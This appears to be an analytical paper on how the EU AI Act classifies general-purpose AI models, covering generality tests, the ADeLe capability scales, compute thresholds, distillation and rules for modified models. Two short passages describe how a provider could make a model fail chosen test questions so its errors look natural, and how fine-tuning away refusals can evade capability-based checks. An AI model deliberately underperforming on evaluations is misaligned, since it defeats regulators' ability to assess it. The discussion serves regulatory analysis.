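A model can earn a high average score, or a high combined score of the kind Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, by excelling in a few areas. The legal definition of a GPAI model also requires breadth, so a regulator needs a way to measure it.

### Four ways to define a general-purpose system

In 2023, before the Act had its final wording, Uuk and colleagues assessed four possible tests: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

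Quantity is the number of distinct tasks a system can do. Under one proposal, a system would qualify as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do about ten tasks from an official EU list without substantial modification. A chatbot would easily meet this test, unlike a face-recognition system. The list is the weak point, because officials would have to decide how finely to divide tasks and keep adding new ones as products appeared.

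Performance is how well a system does those tasks, usually measured by benchmarks. Requiring a minimum level of performance excludes a crude autocomplete program, but regulators would have to agree on a measure and a pass mark for every task on a long list.

Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task. A language model can often sort complaints into unfamiliar categories after seeing a few examples in its prompt, whereas a face-recognition system can't. However, some systems without a fixed purpose don't adapt this way, so a test of adaptability would miss them.

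Emergence is the unpredictable appearance of new abilities as models grow. Researchers have reported more than 100 examples in language models, including modified arithmetic and physics questions. The main problem with using emergence to test for generality is that failing to find it does not show that a system is narrow.

Uuk and colleagues would classify a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests, though they thought the tests worked best together. Developers would find that rule hard to evade, because their system would have to fail all four. But the rule could also classify narrow systems as general-purpose, such as a protein model that gains unexpected abilities only within biology. The final Act combines two of the tests, quantity and performance.

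### Breadth up to a level of difficulty

Even a model that scores about equally on every task may not be general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two test-takers who each correctly answer 15 of 24 questions spread over six tasks. Test-taker A gets something right in every task, while B fails two tasks completely, so A looks more general.

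The comparison changes once the difficulty of the questions is known. B does consistently well on easy questions and fails on hard ones, while A misses every question from one of the four subject areas. The researchers define generality as covering all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty, so B is more general by their definition. To measure generality, evaluators therefore need to know which abilities each question requires and how much of each.

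### How the JRC framework works

Burden and colleagues built their framework for the JRC on this idea. The assessor first decides exactly what to test, including any tools. A calculator, for instance, can raise a language model's arithmetic score, so all models need the same tools. The assessor then excludes any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples.

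The remaining models take tests in four domains:

- **Attention and search:** finding the relevant information in a stream of data.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding content and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and drawing conclusions from rules.

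Most benchmarks mix several abilities, so using one existing benchmark for each domain would not work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities they examined. The framework therefore adopts their procedure, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates every question separately.

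In ADeLe, OpenAI's GPT-4o uses a written scale to rate how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (very high or beyond). For example, a question about a 58-year-old man scored 2 for attention, 3 for comprehension, 3 for logical reasoning and 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Human raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating the whole set by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, although raters who did not help develop the scales might agree with GPT-4o less.

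To estimate a model's logical reasoning, the assessor groups the questions by how much logical reasoning they demand. At each level, the assessor discards questions that demand more of any other ability than of logical reasoning. The assessor discards the question about the 58-year-old man from the level 3 group, because a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge. The assessor then calculates the share of correct answers at each level and fits a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

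The ability score depends less than the average does on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of one set of science questions and had an estimated ability score of 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

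### Combining the domains

Burden and colleagues offer two ways to turn the domain scores into a decision. The regulator can average them and set a cut-off for the average, or set a cut-off for each domain and require a minimum number of passes, such as three out of four.

The following example is invented. It uses a cut-off of 3.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 2.2 |
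| Comprehension and expression | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary average | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| Domains passed | 4 | 2 |

Both models pass on the ordinary average, but only Model A passes if the rule requires three domains. The harmonic mean, which is four divided by the sum of 1/score for each domain, also separates them because low scores reduce it sharply.

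Burden and colleagues suggest that the ordinary average may be a reasonable choice because it is simple and gave almost the same results as the alternatives in their trial. That is a weak reason to adopt it in law, since an ordinary average lets a specialized model offset missing abilities with high scores elsewhere, which a test of breadth should prevent, and the harmonic mean requires no extra testing.

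### The trial on 15 language models

The trial used ADeLe results for models from OpenAI and Meta and for four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its stronger model R1. The table groups the models by the highest of three cut-offs that each model's average score reached.

| Highest cut-off reached | Models and average scores |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | o1 (5.33) |
| 4.0 | o1-mini (4.44), R1-distilled Qwen 32B (4.40), R1-distilled Qwen 14B (4.13) |
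| 3.5 | GPT-4o (3.90), Llama 3.1 405B (3.73), R1-distilled Qwen 7B (3.68), Llama 3.2 90B (3.63) |
| None | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B (2.85), Llama 3.2 11B (2.63), Llama 3.2 3B (2.35), GPT-3.5 Turbo (2.30), Llama 3.2 1B (1.61), Davinci-002 (0.90), Babbage-002 (0.57) |

Of the 15 models, eight pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Using the harmonic mean would not change any of these results. Burden and colleagues take this as a sign that the classification is robust, but all 15 are language models with fairly even abilities. The trial shows that the framework can separate strong language models from weak ones, but it did not test whether the framework can separate broad models from narrow ones, because it included no specialised model like Model B.

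The study favours 4.0 as a cut-off that matches what people intuitively consider general-purpose, and names GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in the study's own results, so it would fail. Llama 3.1 405B would fail too, even though its training compute is high enough for the Act to presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a more serious problem because it belongs to the family behind the first ChatGPT, which made rules for general-purpose models urgent, yet scores well below 3.0, the lowest cut-off that Burden and colleagues considered for the law. They chose the range from 3 to 4 for a policy reason, to limit how many models would qualify, rather than by interpreting "competently".

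### What counts as competent, and who decides

Burden and colleagues want to tie the demand levels to human performance. In their example, about one person in 1,000 can solve a level 3 task. By the same rule, one person in 10,000 can solve a level 4 task. A model would need to succeed at half of such tasks to reach a cut-off of 4.0, which few people would call the minimum for competence.

The levels may not mean this in practice, because nobody has yet calibrated them on a human population. Zhou and colleagues' own rule of thumb differs tenfold, putting level 3 at about one person in 100. Until someone calibrates the levels, a cut-off of 4.0 has no clear meaning outside the scale.

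Calibration would be manageable at the lower levels, where dozens of answers per question are enough. At level 5, a researcher would need about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. The result would also depend on who takes part, since many tasks would look easier with a group of science graduates than with a sample of the whole population.

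The framework leaves the choice of cut-off to the "competent authority", which for GPAI models would in practice be the Commission. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the framework, has since joined the AI Office's scientific panel. Researchers can advise on what a score of 3 or 4 means, but the Commission would have to justify why the law should apply from that score, and revisit the decision as models and tests changed.

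### Domains borrowed from psychology

The four domains come from a list of 14 abilities that draws partly on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities are organised. The framework leaves out the other ten, including memory, planning and social understanding. Planning is a notable omission because many models now carry out long tasks as agents. Burden and colleagues accept that a different selection could be defensible.

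Deriving the domains from AI test results would not obviously work better. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team points out that three such analyses of language models found one, two and three underlying abilities. The number depends on the models and tests in the sample. An ability that all current models share does not show up, because it explains none of the differences between them.

Some evidence suggests that the human-like categories capture something real. Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They measured success by the probability that a correctly answered question had received a higher predicted chance of success than a wrongly answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on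 new tasks, but that figure appears to be GPT-4o's score on this measure for familiar tasks, and it is not a percentage of correct predictions.

In a legal test that requires three passes out of four, replacing one domain with planning could change a model's status. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of categories matters little if researchers then build good predictive models. That may be true for prediction, where a poorly chosen category gets little weight, but a pass-fail test has no such correction. Two of the current domains also overlap, because questions that demand a lot of abstraction tend to demand a lot of logical reasoning, so passing both is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems.

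### Cost, and models that do not take text

Testing a model on all 16,108 questions takes from a few hours of chip time to thousands of hours, depending on the model's size. At $2 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $2,000, compared with roughly $140,000 for a training run of 10^23 FLOP. Cost is therefore a minor objection for any company that can afford to train such a model, but it matters more for a regulator that wants to test hundreds of them. A shorter version with 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability profiles, though Zhou and colleagues recommend the full set for final results.

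Experts could instead assign levels without running a common test, which would be cheaper. The OECD published capability scales of this kind in 2025. They are simpler for policymakers, but a provider that disagreed with its level would have less evidence to examine.

Models that do not take text are harder to test. In principle, the assessor tests each model in the medium it was built for, and competence in one medium is enough. A speech model could answer spoken reasoning questions. But the current ADeLe questions are all text, and nobody has built equivalent sets for images, video or music. An image generator might also fail most of the domains because it has no good way to show logical reasoning in a picture. That result would be hard to reconcile with Recital 99, which treats images as a flexible form of content.

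### Replacing the compute line or settling doubtful cases

The framework is not ready to replace the 10^23 FLOP criterion. Like any benchmark, it can only be applied to a finished model, and the Commission would have to choose a cut-off on a scale that nobody has calibrated. The study's charts of ability against compute are little help in matching scores to compute, because they place every Llama model below 10^23 FLOP, even though training the largest took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

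However, direct testing could be useful for the exceptions to that criterion, which are narrow models above the threshold and general models below it. The Commission has no agreed test for identifying either kind.

Many unusual models could be classified just by checking whether they can take instructions for varied tasks. A transcription model, an image sharpener and a weather model would all fail that check, so they would not need benchmarking. The full test would then be needed mainly for language models of disputed breadth, which the existing questions suit best. Music and image generators that follow instructions would remain hard to classify until someone builds suitable tests.

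The Commission should give high scores more weight than low ones. If a model below the threshold does well in all four domains on questions it has not seen in training, that is good evidence of generality, because its provider has no reason to inflate the result. A low score from a provider that claims its model is narrow is much less convincing. The rating scales are public, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider could use them to choose which questions a model should fail so that its errors look natural.

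## Language models on which compute and test scores disagree

A compute threshold and a test-score threshold can classify the same language model differently. Three open models from 2024 are good examples because their developers published enough information to estimate the models' training compute, and all three were included in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts its training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the comparison looks like this:

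| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | JRC score | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above GPT-4o (0.993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.523 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.108 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.827 | No | Yes |

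The compute threshold captures only Llama, and the score threshold captures only the other two.

DeepSeek's compute figure is plausible given its reported training time. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another review, reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Each chip would then have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is a third of its 16-bit peak and a normal rate. Qwen is closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold and would cross it if its true total were 29% higher than the estimate.

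The test scores are less certain. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on all four tests in the trial, and DeepSeek's own comparison in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also puts it well ahead in mathematics and code. Qwen beat Llama only on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 and was slightly behind on the other two tests. Alibaba called Qwen only "competitive" with Llama. Llama would also have reached the threshold with a score of 50.3% on GPQA-diamond instead of 35.9%, and the trial's result for DeepSeek-R1 on that test was wrong by far more than this 14.4-point gap. The disagreement between compute and test scores is therefore fairly secure for DeepSeek-V3 but may not be for Qwen.

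The result also depends on the reference model. OpenAI's o1-preview is an early version of the model that Hobbhahn and colleagues considered a more realistic reference by July 2025. It scored 2.792, higher than all three of these models. With that score as the threshold, the score rule would have captured none of them, while the compute rule would still have captured Llama.

### Better designs and better data

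Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama used 11 times as many parameters for each token, which explains nearly all of the 11.5-fold difference in compute. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it needs only as much compute as a much smaller model.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a newer model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. It is about as large as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on slightly more tokens, yet its training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/29 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

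General progress in training methods also matters. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models, in a study cited by Erben and colleagues, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart, so this trend would explain only a factor of about 1.5 in their compute difference. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 6.2 at that rate, and The Future Society's compute estimate for GPT-4 is 6.5 times DeepSeek-V3's total. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore close to the trend, and much of its contrast with Llama arises because Llama's conventional design used a lot of compute for its results. The trend is uncertain for the largest models because controlled experiments at that scale are too expensive.

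A model's tokeniser can affect its training compute. Meta's tokeniser for Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. The same English text therefore takes about 20% fewer tokens and, in a model of the same size, about 20% less training compute.

Developers can also choose better data over more data. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that Alibaba had a set of 12 trillion tokens but trained its larger Qwen2 models on a higher-quality set of 7 trillion. Training the 72-billion-parameter model therefore took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of about 5.2 × 10^24. Under a compute threshold, the model counts as a smaller effort even if the cleaner data made it better.

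The amount of training data can matter more than model size at the lower line, 10^23 FLOP, too. *UberWeb* lists LFM-2.5-1.2B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a model with 8 billion parameters from the data company DatologyAI at 4.8 × 10^22. The smaller model is above the line because its developer used 28 times as many tokens.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and learned from a model with 288 billion, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

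Maverick's classification can also depend on whether the compute used to *run* the teacher is counted. Maverick's own training takes 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion operations per token. If the teacher also processes every token, its forward passes add 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion. Maverick would reach 10^25 FLOP after 98 trillion tokens if these passes are excluded, but after about 15 trillion, roughly the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, if they are included. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which seems to include these passes, but its examples do not mention them.

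Distillation can transfer a lot of ability to a smaller model. In the trial by Burden and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 outscored Llama 3.1 405B. Pre-training a Qwen2.5 model of that size takes about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the total for Llama.

Synthetic data can improve a model's score on a single skill with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems with about 2% more compute. Earlier models needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But small models like this one remain less flexible across subjects, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence that they can replace large ones.

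Unlike the teacher's training, the generation of private synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate training data for Qwen2. If it did the same for Qwen2.5-72B with a 72-billion-parameter model, that model would have had to generate about 15 trillion tokens, including rejected drafts, to add the 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP needed to reach the threshold. That is nearly as much text as the whole training set, so Qwen2.5-72B probably stayed below the threshold.

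### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP made up 80% of R1's total compute, that total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold.

Ability increased much more than compute did. V3 scored 55.1% on GPQA-diamond in the JRC trial, and R1 scored 71.7% when Epoch AI tested it. The 17-point difference is approximate because the testers were different. Replacing V3's result with R1's on that test alone would raise V3's combined score from 1.83 to 2.37.

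A compute threshold can still work when developers use reinforcement learning, because the compute used for the model's attempts at its training tasks counts towards the total. Developers that use a lot of compute at this stage will therefore move closer to the threshold. The harder case is a developer that keeps the same pre-trained model and repeatedly improves it with later stages that use little compute. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would stop working if this became the normal way to improve models. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when spending on training was still growing quickly.

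There is little evidence on this point. DeepSeek was the only developer of leading reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training, so Erben and colleagues based their analysis partly on informal conversations with AI company employees.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model can improve its answer by writing out many intermediate steps. Other methods have the model produce several answers and select the best, or search through possible next steps. These methods all use extra compute each time someone asks a question, and that compute does not count towards the training total.

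A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 74 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to generate each token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, and one of 20,000 tokens takes 1.5 × 10^15, or 40 times as much. If the longer answer is right and the shorter one wrong, the model's useful ability has changed without any change in its training compute.

Erben and colleagues leave this compute out because they expect companies further down the supply chain to apply such methods. That is true of a firm that builds its own search procedure around a downloaded model, but it is less convincing for o1 and similar products, where the developer trains the model to reason at length and sells it that way. The developer could report how much reasoning it allows per question, but that would be hard to add to the training total because the amount varies by user and task.

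Test scores reflect longer reasoning only if the tester allows enough tokens, and the JRC trial did not allow enough for DeepSeek-R1. A score-based rule therefore has to specify a token limit, and a limit that suits this year's models may be too low for next year's.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies modify someone else's model. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

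The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If a company retrains all the parameters, the rule amounts to a limit on data. For Qwen2.5-72B, a third of the original compute is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on 6 trillion tokens, a third of the original 18 trillion.

Some developers keep their compute figures secret. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model. The table shows how much this would matter if the figures for the three models were unavailable.

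| Original model | Limit if its compute is known (FLOP) | Fallback limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, as a model with systemic risk | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback would lower the limit for Qwen nearly 80-fold, to about 77 billion tokens of training. A company that made only a modest modification could therefore become a provider because the original developer was secretive.

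When the original compute is known, few modifications come close to the limit. DeepSeek trained the distilled Qwen models on about 800,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, the training would have used 16 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the limit for a Qwen2.5 model.

R1 is more troubling. If another company had turned V3 into R1, it would have added compute equal to about a quarter of V3's and stayed below the one-third limit, despite producing one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third, which would make that argument harder. DeepSeek itself could not use the exemption, because the Commission treats a provider's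 later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The one-third rule also fits awkwardly with the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a company spends 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on modifying Qwen2.5-72B. The Commission's counting rules include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on, so the new version's total is about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet the company would not normally count as the provider, because its modification used less than a third of the original model's compute. The guidelines cover modifications to models already in the upper class, but not modifications that take a model over the threshold.

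### Chains of small modifications

Several companies often modify the same open model in turn, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up their modifications. The guidelines also do not specify whether a later company should compare its work with the first developer's model or with the version it received.

Suppose five companies modify DeepSeek-V3 in turn, each adding 30% of the compute behind the version it starts from. Total compute grows 3.7-fold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold, although no company has added more than one third of the compute behind the version it modified. If each company instead adds 30% of DeepSeek-V3's original compute, it takes seven modifications to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

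One company could try to do the same by splitting a large modification into stages. The Commission would have good reason to add those stages together, but the guidelines do not cover this either. Such splitting is probably uncommon for now, since a modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary GPAI model only has to document its own changes. Companies would have more reason to split modifications of a model in the upper class, where the duties are heavier.

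### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring what a modification changes instead of how much compute it takes. In their preferred method, an assessor runs the tests from the JRC's generality framework on the original and modified models, which gives each model a score in four domains, and then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores.

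In an invented example, a model starts at 3.0 in every domain and the regulator sets the threshold for a new model at 1.0. Three companies in turn raise every score by 0.1. Each step is a change of 0.4, which is below the threshold, but the third version differs from the original by 1.2 and counts as new. If a fourth company reversed one of the steps, the difference would fall to 0.8, but the compute total would keep rising.

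Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. That helps if each company knows only the effect of its own work. But an assessor could detect a long chain of changes with any of the measures by comparing the latest version directly with the original, so the baseline matters more than the formula.

A second method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two models each assign 80% probability to the right answer on questions with four options. If the models were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If their actual agreement is 0.90, the index is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. This method can detect changes in a narrow field, but the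 result depends heavily on which questions are used. The researchers favour the four-domain method because the law defines GPAI models by their breadth.

That choice makes some unsafe modifications hard to detect. A company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or teach it one hazardous skill, and barely change its scores in the four domains. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. The one-third rule also misses these modifications, because they can take very little compute.

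Testing every modified model would be a burden, so the researchers also consider proxies such as cost, compute and the amount and variety of data. None has a fixed relationship with behaviour, since some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added parameters and cost much less than full retraining, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The researchers therefore propose experiments that vary one type of modification at a time and measure how much the domain scores change. If a proxy predicts that change well enough, the regulator can base a threshold on it.

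They did not run those experiments or suggest a threshold. The Commission's one-third figure is not based on such an experiment either. In the guidelines, the Commission justifies it by the "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly.

### Compute as a first filter

Erben and colleagues accept many of these problems but still defend compute thresholds. They argue that developers can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can check it, and that a threshold only needs to serve as a first filter because the Commission can also designate models below it.

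Compute can give regulators early information about a model, but only if its planned compute is near or above the threshold. Meta could have given notice of Llama 3.1 405B before training it, when no test could have measured its abilities. DeepSeek-V3's training plan would not have prompted a notice. Much of R1's gain came after pre-training, so even a regulator that knew V3's exact compute would have learned little about how capable R1 would be.

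Compute is also harder to misreport than a test score. DeepSeek's figures for parameters, data and chip time are consistent with each other, whereas a token limit alone ruined R1's test result. But developers can lower their compute without misreporting anything, by using a sparse design, distilling a stronger model or starting from someone else's weights. Erben and colleagues argue that using less compute "fundamentally constrains model capabilities". This is reasonable to expect when developers use the same methods, but DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama with less than a tenth of the compute.

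The argument for using compute as a first filter depends on whether its errors get corrected. Llama's case is easier to correct, because Meta can use the model's test results to argue that it no longer belongs among the most advanced. For DeepSeek-V3, the Commission has to act, though the model's strong results were public and hard to miss. A closed model with few published results could escape attention for longer. Erben and colleagues expect leading developers to spend their efficiency gains on larger training runs. If they are right, most models below the compute threshold will trail the frontier, which is acceptable for a rule aimed at the frontier but not for one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

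The filter is weakest for modified models. If a company used little compute to turn an ordinary model into a much more capable one, the Commission would have to establish that the company was a provider before imposing upper-tier duties on it.
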